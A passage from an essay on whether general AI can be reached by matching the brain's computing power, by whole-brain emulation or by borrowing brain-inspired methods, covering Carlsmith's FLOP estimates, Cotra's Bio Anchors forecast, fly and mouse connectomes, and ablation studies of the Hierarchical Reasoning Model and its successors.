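Another method starts from a program that performs one of the brain's tasks. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.

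The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith supposes that it devotes 1% of its capacity to tasks of this kind, which would be between 0.01% and 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity. He also supposes that a network would need 100 times more computing to match people fully, since existing ones made mistakes on altered pictures that people recognised easily. Using the larger share, the estimate for the whole brain is:

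10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

The smaller share gives 10¹⁶. Carlsmith calls his two assumptions "very made-up", and other reasonable ones give answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

Estimates from the retina vary even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which he thought would take 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. The same scaling from newer artificial networks that predict the retina's signals gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, since it can also anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting, but the newer networks may use far more arithmetic than they need to predict its signals.

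### The limit set by heat

The brain's energy supply suggests an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, a device that erases one bit of information must use at least this much energy, which it gives off as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary FLOP erases many bits, so with circuits designed like today's, even an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do only about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

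Matching a brain could take more computing power than these figures, because a machine can in theory carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits, and the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the figures, partly because several of the experts were confident that it is far lower.

### From one second to thirty years

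Many computers are now fast enough to match Carlsmith's central estimate. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 400 times that estimate. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ at the precision common in AI, which roughly equals the estimate. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That would match 1.5 million brains on the central estimate, and would still match 1.5 brains if each needed 10²¹ FLOP per second.

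But a computer also needs software, and AI developers create it by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished program. ResNet-152, an image network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The nearest human equivalent to a training run is growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

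The next table shows how the uncertainty affects each total and compares the totals with the computation used to train two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and xAI's Grok 4 (2025). The training figures, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, come from Epoch AI.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
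|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 2,200 | 53,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10²³ | 22 | 530 |
| 10¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁹ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Training GPT-4 took more computation than a brain does in a lifetime, unless the brain performs more than about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model whose training Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the top of the range for a brain's lifetime.

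In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Newer models may have used more computing, since the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The developers of closed models no longer publish the figures, so Epoch AI has to infer them from hardware, training time or public statements, and sometimes from test scores. When it checked the test-score method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing power, for which the plausible range covers a factor of 10,000.

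### Has AI reached Kokotajlo's milestone?

Kokotajlo's proposed milestone is a neural network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. In his 2021 dialogue, the optimist, Shorty, says the biggest network is a thousandth of the brain's size and expects human-level AI within a few years of the milestone. Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to measure "size" and "training time", so whether AI has reached the milestone depends on the measures chosen.

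As far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, no AI model has as many adjustable connections as a human brain. The nearest equivalent to a synapse is a parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but withheld the number for GPT-4. Among models with published counts, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. A brain has between 100 and 1,000 times as many synapses as Kimi K2 has parameters. Even a model with ten trillion parameters would have only one for every 10 to 100 synapses.

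If the lifetime half means total computing, AI has probably passed it. A network can do this while being much smaller than a brain because it trains on far more text than anyone could read. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each word or word fragment, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion of these:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 40 lifetimes on the central estimate. If a network had 10¹⁴ parameters, as many as the lowest count of synapses, and used all of them for every word, training it on the same text would take about 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 19 times as much as training Grok 4 took.

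GPT-4 couldn't match people across most intellectual tasks, so if the central estimate is right, a lifetime's worth of computing doesn't produce AGI on its own. Shorty's prediction hasn't clearly failed, because he allowed a few more years and AI hasn't met the size condition. Some evidence supports him. On the central estimate, GPT-3 used about a third of a lifetime's computing and GPT-4 used 22 lifetimes' worth, and language models became useful for a much wider range of work between the two. However, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 all fall within the range from 10²² to 10²⁶ that Carlsmith's figures imply for a lifetime, so the comparison is too imprecise to predict when AGI will arrive.

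The claim about scale therefore holds only loosely. Broadly capable AI systems have used roughly as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime, but the amount of computing doesn't determine how capable a system is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

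### How Cotra's forecast fared

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a 2020 forecast known as Bio Anchors. She made several guesses, most of them based on biology, about how much computing it would take to train AGI. She then weighted the guesses and calculated when developers would be able to afford that much computing.

Some of her guesses depended on the length of the tasks the AI had to learn to plan. If a brain-sized system gets feedback on its performance after one second, each piece of feedback requires 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the feedback comes after a week, each piece requires about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 600,000 times as much. Her final estimate put AGI in the 2050s.

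Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, concludes that this forecast was about twenty years too late. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she expected better methods to make each FLOP only about 30% more productive every year. Epoch AI later put the gain at about 200%, meaning that a FLOP became three times as useful each year. Including growth in computing itself, she expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates produce about 600-fold and 140,000-fold growth. An updated version of her model with the corrected numbers gives 2030.

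AGI by Cotra's definition hasn't arrived, so the review compares her date with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. It finds the error in the assumed rate of progress, not in the estimate of the brain. Astral Codex Ten adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, would barely change the result. Cotra's record therefore doesn't yet show whether the brain was the right thing to measure.

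### What the comparison leaves out

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so its connections aren't random, and a total of the computing a brain does in one lifetime leaves out that work. One of Cotra's guesses tried to include it by adding up the computing in the brains of all animals throughout evolutionary history, which came to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, or 2 × 10¹⁸ times Grok 4's training. Nematodes, which are mostly tiny worms, did nearly all of this computing. Most of it had nothing to do with making people intelligent, so the figure is no guide to how much computing engineers need.

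The totals for AI also omit some searching. Companies run many experiments before a large training run, and the published estimates usually cover only the final run. Language models also learn from text in which people have already written down what they know. Nobody can confidently convert these advantages into FLOP. The objection is a good reason to distrust the lifetime total as a threshold, but it doesn't provide a better threshold.

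Another difficulty is that a parameter is one stored number, whereas a synapse also has its own timing and its own way of changing. On Carlsmith's figures, a typical synapse passes at most one spike per second, while a language model that writes 50 words a second can use the same parameter 50 times in that second. A network with a hundredth as many connections as a brain could therefore do a comparable amount of arithmetic. The number of connections matters more for memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic strengths in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

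Kokotajlo's comparison with aviation also lacks an equivalent of the physics that designers used to calculate how much power an aeroplane needed. AI researchers have found that a network's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as they add computing, but they can't work out from this measured trend how few errors a system must make before it can manage a company or design an experiment. The amount of computing required also keeps changing. If each FLOP becomes three times as useful every year, a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 would take about 4 × 10²¹ in 2025.

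### Twenty watts

The brain's energy use is much easier to measure than its computing power. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, which has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts according to Epoch AI, would use that much in 17 seconds at full power.

That data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so it uses roughly 1,600 watts per H100 equivalent, including cooling. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it is about 80 times as efficient as the data centre. At 10¹⁷ it would be about 8,000 times as efficient, and at 10¹³ it would be slightly less efficient. The efficiency comparison therefore depends on the same uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power.

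The gap affects cost more than capability. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 1,600 watts costs 16 cents an hour. The hardware costs more. New Carlisle's price of $35 billion comes to $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, or about $1.40 an hour over four years. If matching a brain took 100 chips, electricity and hardware together would cost about $160 an hour. That price would deter some employers, but it wouldn't change what the system could do.

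Energy does limit where people can put such machines and how many they can run. A robot would need a heavy battery to carry a computer that uses 1,600 watts. A million copies of a system, each running on one chip, would draw 1.6 gigawatts, more than all of New Carlisle can supply.

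## Could general intelligence be built by copying a brain in detail?

Training a network is one way to produce the software for AGI. Another is brain emulation, in which researchers measure a particular brain in great detail and turn the measurements into a computer model that does what the brain did.

If a computer can reproduce thinking, a sufficiently faithful copy of a person's brain should be able to do what that person can do, even if nobody knows how the brain does it. Nobody could have invented the aeroplane by copying a bird in detail. A computer copy of a pigeon can't fly, and a copy of its bones and muscles in wood and wire would have the wrong weight and strength.

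This kind of copying has worked for a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording studied a simulated chip whose wiring came from photographs of a real one. However, the people who made the simulation knew exactly how a transistor switches, and copying a brain would require similar knowledge of neurons and synapses.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the original scheme in *Whole Brain Emulation*, following a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They assumed that modeling the brain accurately at some intermediate level of detail would reproduce everything above that level, including intelligence. They also assumed that scientists can understand the components at that level and that computers will be able to simulate them.

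Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation much as Rapaport does, but they require an emulation to reproduce the original's internal causes only at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

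### From dead tissue to a working model

Researchers begin by preserving a dead brain with chemicals. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses. This destroys the brain and captures its structure at one moment, so they have to record any activity beforehand. A newer method, expansion microscopy, embeds the tissue in a gel that swells in water. Once the tissue is about 16 times its original width, a light microscope can show the synapses, and dyes can mark particular proteins.

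The next step is to trace the wiring. Software follows each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has wrongly joined two neurons or split one. In a sample of human cortex, these corrections took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to reduce this work with protein barcodes. Viruses make each neuron produce a random selection of 18 marker proteins, which allows up to 262,144 (2¹⁸) combinations. Software can then use the markers to match two pieces of a neuron across a gap. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

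Tracing is slow but works, while inferring the strength and type of each connection is much harder. Electron microscope images show how many synapses join two neurons, and software can often predict from them whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. But as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a wiring map leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of the cells. Expansion microscopy can reveal some of the molecules that determine these properties, but so far only about 20 proteins at a time and in small samples.

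Researchers then have to write equations for each cell. The equations can be as simple as those in Shiu's fly model, or divide the neuron into compartments with several kinds of ion channel, which adds many more unknown numbers. The best way to set these numbers is to record what the cells do in a living animal, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best results at about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, the most anyone has recorded is about a million of 70 million neurons, at two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual pulses. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. For most of a mouse or human brain, researchers would therefore have to work out what cells do from their structure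 and molecules, and nobody can yet do this reliably.

The model also needs a body, or at least signals like those a body would send. Simulated bodies are fairly advanced for worms and flies. An emulated person who only had to read and write might manage with a cruder body, but nobody knows how crude it could be.

The last step is to compare the model's activity and behaviour with the animal's in situations researchers didn't use to build the model, and then see whether silencing the same cells has the same effect in both. The second test matters because many combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so a model can match the recordings even if its settings are wrong. Researchers haven't agreed on a set of tests for deciding whether an emulation has succeeded.

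### The worm, forty years on

John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans in 1986. BAAIWorm (2024), one of the most complete models of the worm, simulates 136 of these neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. However, its builders checked their cell models against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and the model can't learn.

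Critics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation doesn't work. Schons replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* that worms are unusually hard to record from because they bend into shapes that tracking software can't follow. This explains why the data are missing, but it doesn't show that a model with the data would succeed. In 2024 a group led by Quilee Simeon trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how quickly predictions improved with more data, the group estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead this way would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

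### The fly and its imitators

The first complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. A later map of a male fly covers the whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the legs and wings, so modellers can in principle connect the brain to a simulated body.

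The best-tested model of the whole fly brain is still the feeding and grooming model by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody, including Shiu's group, has yet simulated a fly's brain with every neuron at its normal resting activity.

The start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu works, has since announced that it put a complete emulation of a fly's brain into a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the published code was for the brain model, which is based on Shiu's 2024 paper, but Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives the model's accuracy as 95%, but the published figure is 91%, from tests of the brain model without a body.

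Outsiders need the missing code because a program that connects a brain to a body can produce much of the behaviour itself. If a few active neurons trigger a ready-made walking routine, the fly will walk well whatever the rest of the brain is doing. One useful test would be to shuffle the connections. If the fly still behaved normally, the wiring would not explain its behaviour.

The male fly's map led to many amateur projects in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers used it to play Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault, who looked at the projects whose code he could find, writes that "we have not uploaded flies". He concluded that most of the projects don't cover the full path from sensation to movement. For example, a simulated fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on one song and makes little use of what it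 sees. In other projects, the programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, so the wiring hardly mattered.

### Pieces of mouse and human brain

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive, so they can compare structure with activity in the same tissue. But by January 2025 they had proofread the tracing of only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Its first release included about 16,000 cells, and people had fully proofread 104 of them.

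Much larger simulations exist, but they aren't copies of anyone's brain. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, and its software connected them mainly according to how close their branches came. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes, each holding far more than a single circuit. The simulated activity correlated at 0.75 with a real scan across the cortex, but the researchers had tuned the model to match such scans. Their work shows that computers can simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it provides little evidence about whether a copy of a real brain's wiring would think.

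### From fly to mouse to human

The amount of data depends on the volume of the brain and the size of the smallest cube in the image, called a voxel. With voxels 10 nanometres wide and two bytes for each one, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres takes:

500 × 10¹⁸ nm³ ÷ 10³ nm³ × 2 bytes = 10¹⁸ bytes, or 1 exabyte

The table extends this calculation to the fly and the human. It assumes a microscope with 91 electron beams that continuously records 200 million voxels a second, and a cost of $100 per neuron, about what researchers have recently paid to map neurons in young zebrafish.

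| | Adult fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Image data | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2.4 billion terabytes |
| Time on one microscope | 2 days | 80 years | 190,000 years |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

Images of a whole human brain would fill about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, though compression could make them about 100 times smaller. The estimated cost per neuron is probably too low for mammals, since each mouse neuron has about 25 times as much tissue to image as a fly neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

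Schons now thinks $100 million and five years would be enough to map a mouse brain, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google. By his figures, PATHFINDER allows proofreading at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, so a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If people had to do all of that work, paying them about $13 an hour would use up his budget and leave nothing for microscopes. His estimate therefore depends on barcodes removing most of the remaining proofreading, and nobody has yet tried them on a whole brain.

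The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that just imaging a human brain would cost about $100 billion with electron microscopes, or $4 billion with faster expansion microscopes that nobody has yet built. These figures are rough, and the AI model Claude wrote much of the supporting appendix. Proofreading would take 300 billion hours at 3.5 hours per neuron, so emulating a human brain would require almost fully automatic tracing.

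Computing power is a smaller problem. Schons estimates that a model of a human brain with very simple neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, mainly to hold the data in memory. The largest AI data centres already have many times that number.

### Is the wiring enough?

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's slogan "I am my connectome" expresses the view that a brain's wiring is what matters about it. The best evidence for this view is the success of Shiu's fly model. But Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. The fly model's success is therefore weaker evidence about people.

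Some of the evidence on the other side also comes from the worm, whose neurons communicate through chemicals that bypass the wiring as well as through the wiring itself. The worm makes more than 300 kinds of small signalling protein, and researchers have identified 461 pairings between these proteins and the receptors they act on. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no model of the worm includes this signalling.

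But many details may not matter. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to 40% or 50% of their synaptic connections, and both still crawl, feed and find food, so a working worm can't depend on one exact set of connections. A copy with half of its connections wrong might still fail, because each worm's wiring grew in a way that kept its circuits working, and a tracing program's mistakes wouldn't tend to do that.

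*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that scientists can probably model how neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds or seconds. The greater uncertainty is about how synapses change over hours and days, which depends on complicated chemistry inside the cell. Researchers can't easily measure these changes, because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each sample can be imaged only once. Without the right rules for how synapses change, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but couldn't form lasting memories.

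As evidence that learning is sensitive to chemistry, the memo cites the effects of drugs, lost sleep and small genetic differences. I think this is a bigger problem for copying a particular person than for building AGI. Someone taking an antidepressant may learn and feel differently, but is still generally intelligent. Likewise, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might be a poor copy of the original person but still think capably, unless the errors pushed it into states that no living brain enters, which the memo warns could happen.

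Zanichelli and colleagues propose that researchers measure wiring, molecules and activity in the same small animal (a worm, fish or fly), build the most detailed model they can, and then find out which details it needs. This seems the right order, although an answer for worms may not hold for people.

### A complete map of a language model

A complete map of a system can leave most of its behavior unexplained. Researchers can explain only a small part of what a large language model does, even though its developers know every weight, can record the activity of every unit, and can rerun a prompt with a single number changed. A wiring map of a brain contains less information, because it lacks the exact strengths of the connections and the rules by which they change. Reading the brain's algorithms off its wiring, as some versions of the transfer claim require, is therefore likely to be at least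 as hard as explaining a language model.

Yet anyone with a language model's files can run a perfect copy of it without understanding how it works, because the accompanying code specifies exactly what to do with each weight. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, and they know the rounded model usually works almost as well because they test it against the original.

Someone copying a brain doesn't have this advantage. They have to decide what to measure before they have a working copy, and the scan destroys the original. If they later found they needed a protein they hadn't labelled, they would have to start again with another brain. So people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, but they would need to know how its parts work and how precisely to measure them. They could avoid choosing what to measure only by recording everything down to the molecules, which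 no existing method can do for even one whole neuron.

### Could emulation come first?

Schons thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, but not in the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate, but it isn't independent, because it describes the 2025 report that Schons helped write. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so it considers emulation unlikely to arrive first.

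I agree, even if AGI takes longer than that. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and it wouldn't make sense to spend billions of dollars scanning a person before there is a convincing mouse emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. More money would help, but some of the work has to happen in sequence, because researchers need to know which molecules matter before they scan a large brain.

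Better AI would also speed up emulation, since AI programs already do most of the tracing. But the same progress would bring AGI closer by other routes. Emulation would be more likely to come first if AI stalled well short of AGI for several decades while brain imaging kept improving. If AGI came first, a human emulation would still take at least about another year by the memo's estimate, because of the time needed to prepare and image the tissue and test the method on mice.

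## Does general AI need more of the brain's methods?

AI engineers have borrowed from brain science since the 1940s without copying any particular brain. The borrowed ideas were usually simple, and most became useful only after engineers added something that brains lack.

### What AI took from brain science

Hubel and Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one small part of the scene. Other cells seem to pool those signals, so they respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers that imitate these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Engineers call this design a convolutional network.

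LeCun's network used the same weights at every position in the picture. A detector that covers a square of 3 × 3 dots needs nine weights. A picture of 100 × 100 dots contains 98 × 98 = 9,604 such squares, so separate detectors would need 86,436 weights, and each detector would have to learn what an edge looks like from its own patch. A brain can't share weights like this, because every synapse is physically separate. Convolutional networks came to dominate image recognition only after 2012, when researchers in Toronto used graphics chips to train one on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Zador and colleagues suggest that the decades-long delay may reflect a shortage of people who knew both neuroscience and AI. The lack of fast chips and labelled pictures probably explains at least as much of the delay.

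Zador and colleagues also say that animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. The behaviour certainly did, because in the 1980s Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton built on psychologists' equations for how an animal's expectations change when a reward surprises it. But the mathematics for working backwards from future rewards came from Richard Bellman's research on planning in the 1950s, and researchers linked the algorithm to dopamine neurons after it had been developed.

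Experience replay has a similarly mixed history. DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari video games stored its last million experiences. After every four actions it learned from 32 of them, picked at random, so it used each experience about eight times on average. According to R&D World, this method lets a system learn much more from the same amount of play and keeps a run of similar experiences from dominating its learning. DeepMind described the method as biologically inspired, because the hippocampus replays recent events during rest. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland argue that intelligent agents need two learning systems, a slow one like the cortex for general knowledge and a fast one like the hippocampus for single events. They add that replay lets an animal give more weight to experiences that matter for its goals. However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience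 replay to make better use of scarce data in 1992, three years before the first version of the two-system theory.

An AI method can resemble something in the brain without having been borrowed from it. The Transmitter's list of borrowings includes dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network doesn't depend too much on any of them, and compares it to synapses failing to transmit. But dropout's inventors compared it to sexual reproduction, which favours genes that work well in many combinations. The influence of brain research on computer design is easier to document. The Transmitter notes that John von Neumann's 1945 design for the modern computer cited only one paper, by McCulloch and Pitts on idealised neurons.

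DeepMind's Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) wrote in *AI and Neuroscience* that neuroscience's contribution to AI is often overlooked. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a longer review by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), added that the two fields had come to collaborate less. The transformer, whose design does not resemble the brain's, appeared the same summer. The other main causes of progress since then (more text, more chips, and training on problems whose answers a program can check) also owe little to neuroscience.

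### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use computing power have been the most effective in 70 years of AI research, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computers will never get faster, so they build human knowledge into their programs. Computing then becomes much cheaper, and programs that use a general method such as search or learning overtake them. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human strategy.

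Sutton's second point, reposted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, is that the contents of minds are too complex to program by hand, so he wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover that complexity.

This is a good argument against programming a machine with our ideas about space, objects or other people. It is a much weaker argument against copying how a brain learns, because a learning rule is a meta-method. Sutton noted that successful vision networks kept convolution. His argument does suggest that any borrowed method must keep improving as engineers give it more computing power. Most brain-like learning rules proposed so far haven't done so.

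### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, released a model that allowed an unusually direct test of whether copying the brain helps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design based on three features of the brain: higher areas of the cortex handle more abstract information than lower ones, different levels work at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first attempt. The model, HRM, has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model.

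HRM has two modules, which are both small transformers. The fast one updates at every step, while the slow one waits until the fast one has taken several:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

slow state ← G(slow state, fast state), once every T steps

In the experiments, HRM runs the fast module twice for each run of the slow one and does this twice per pass, for a total of six runs. It then produces an answer from the slow module's state and can begin another pass from where it stopped, up to 16 passes. Each module has four layers, so a puzzle can go through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers of processing. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights.

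The best-known test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. It also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

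Wang and colleagues then looked for a resemblance to real brains. They measured how many directions each module's activity varies in, using this formula:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

The ratio is 3 if activity varies equally in three directions and 1 if it varies in only one. The two modules had almost equal ratios before training. After training, the slow module's ratio was about 90 and the fast one's was about 30, so the threefold difference came from learning. In the mouse cortex, the ratio in higher areas is about 2.25 times that in lower areas. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational and doesn't show that the model needs the difference to reason well.

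### What happened when researchers removed parts

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM independently and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model.

Its researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system. When they swapped the two modules for an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score dropped by only about 5 percentage points, and HRM's extra computing may explain part of that gap. The repeated passes mattered much more. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the passes in training, rather than from the extra computing they allowed on the test. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only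 one on the test beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

The repeated passes are a form of feedback, one of the three brain features that Wang and colleagues started from. ARC Prize's result therefore counts against the hierarchy of fast and slow modules, but not against every brain-like part of the design. However, engineers didn't need neuroscience to think of the loop. ARC Prize points out that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier network that also refined its answers repeatedly and decided when to stop.

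Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built a model with no biological rationale, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It uses a single two-layer network. It stores a proposed answer and separate working notes, and updates the notes several times before revising the answer. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0% on the same public puzzles. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

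Her tests on the hard Sudokus show which of HRM's features helped:

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for tracing errors | 56.5% |
| TRM with one stored state | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven stored states | 77.6% |

The fourth row is the most informative. To save memory, HRM traces an error back only through each module's last update, which Wang and colleagues defended partly as more plausible for a brain. Tracing the error through a whole round of updates raised TRM's score by 31 points, so the more brain-like way of learning worked much worse in this case.

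A later paper, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), found that transformers with a loop but only one state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, while networks without such a loop still got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. It also found that HRM's modules don't consistently function as a slow planner and a fast worker. The slow state holds the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast state holds the unfinished path in mazes. Replacing the fast state midway with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points.

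In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, managed with one state by letting its parts change at different speeds. Each number s in the state has its own rate a:

new s = (1 − a) × old s + a × network's latest output

With a rate of 1, s keeps only the latest output. With a rate of 1/49, an output still has 54% of its original weight after 30 more updates. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the state. At the end of training, it solved 91.2% of the Sudokus with a range of rates, 81.9% with one slow rate throughout, and 55.0% with no averaging. It scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-2 score is higher than TRM's by less than one puzzle out of 120.

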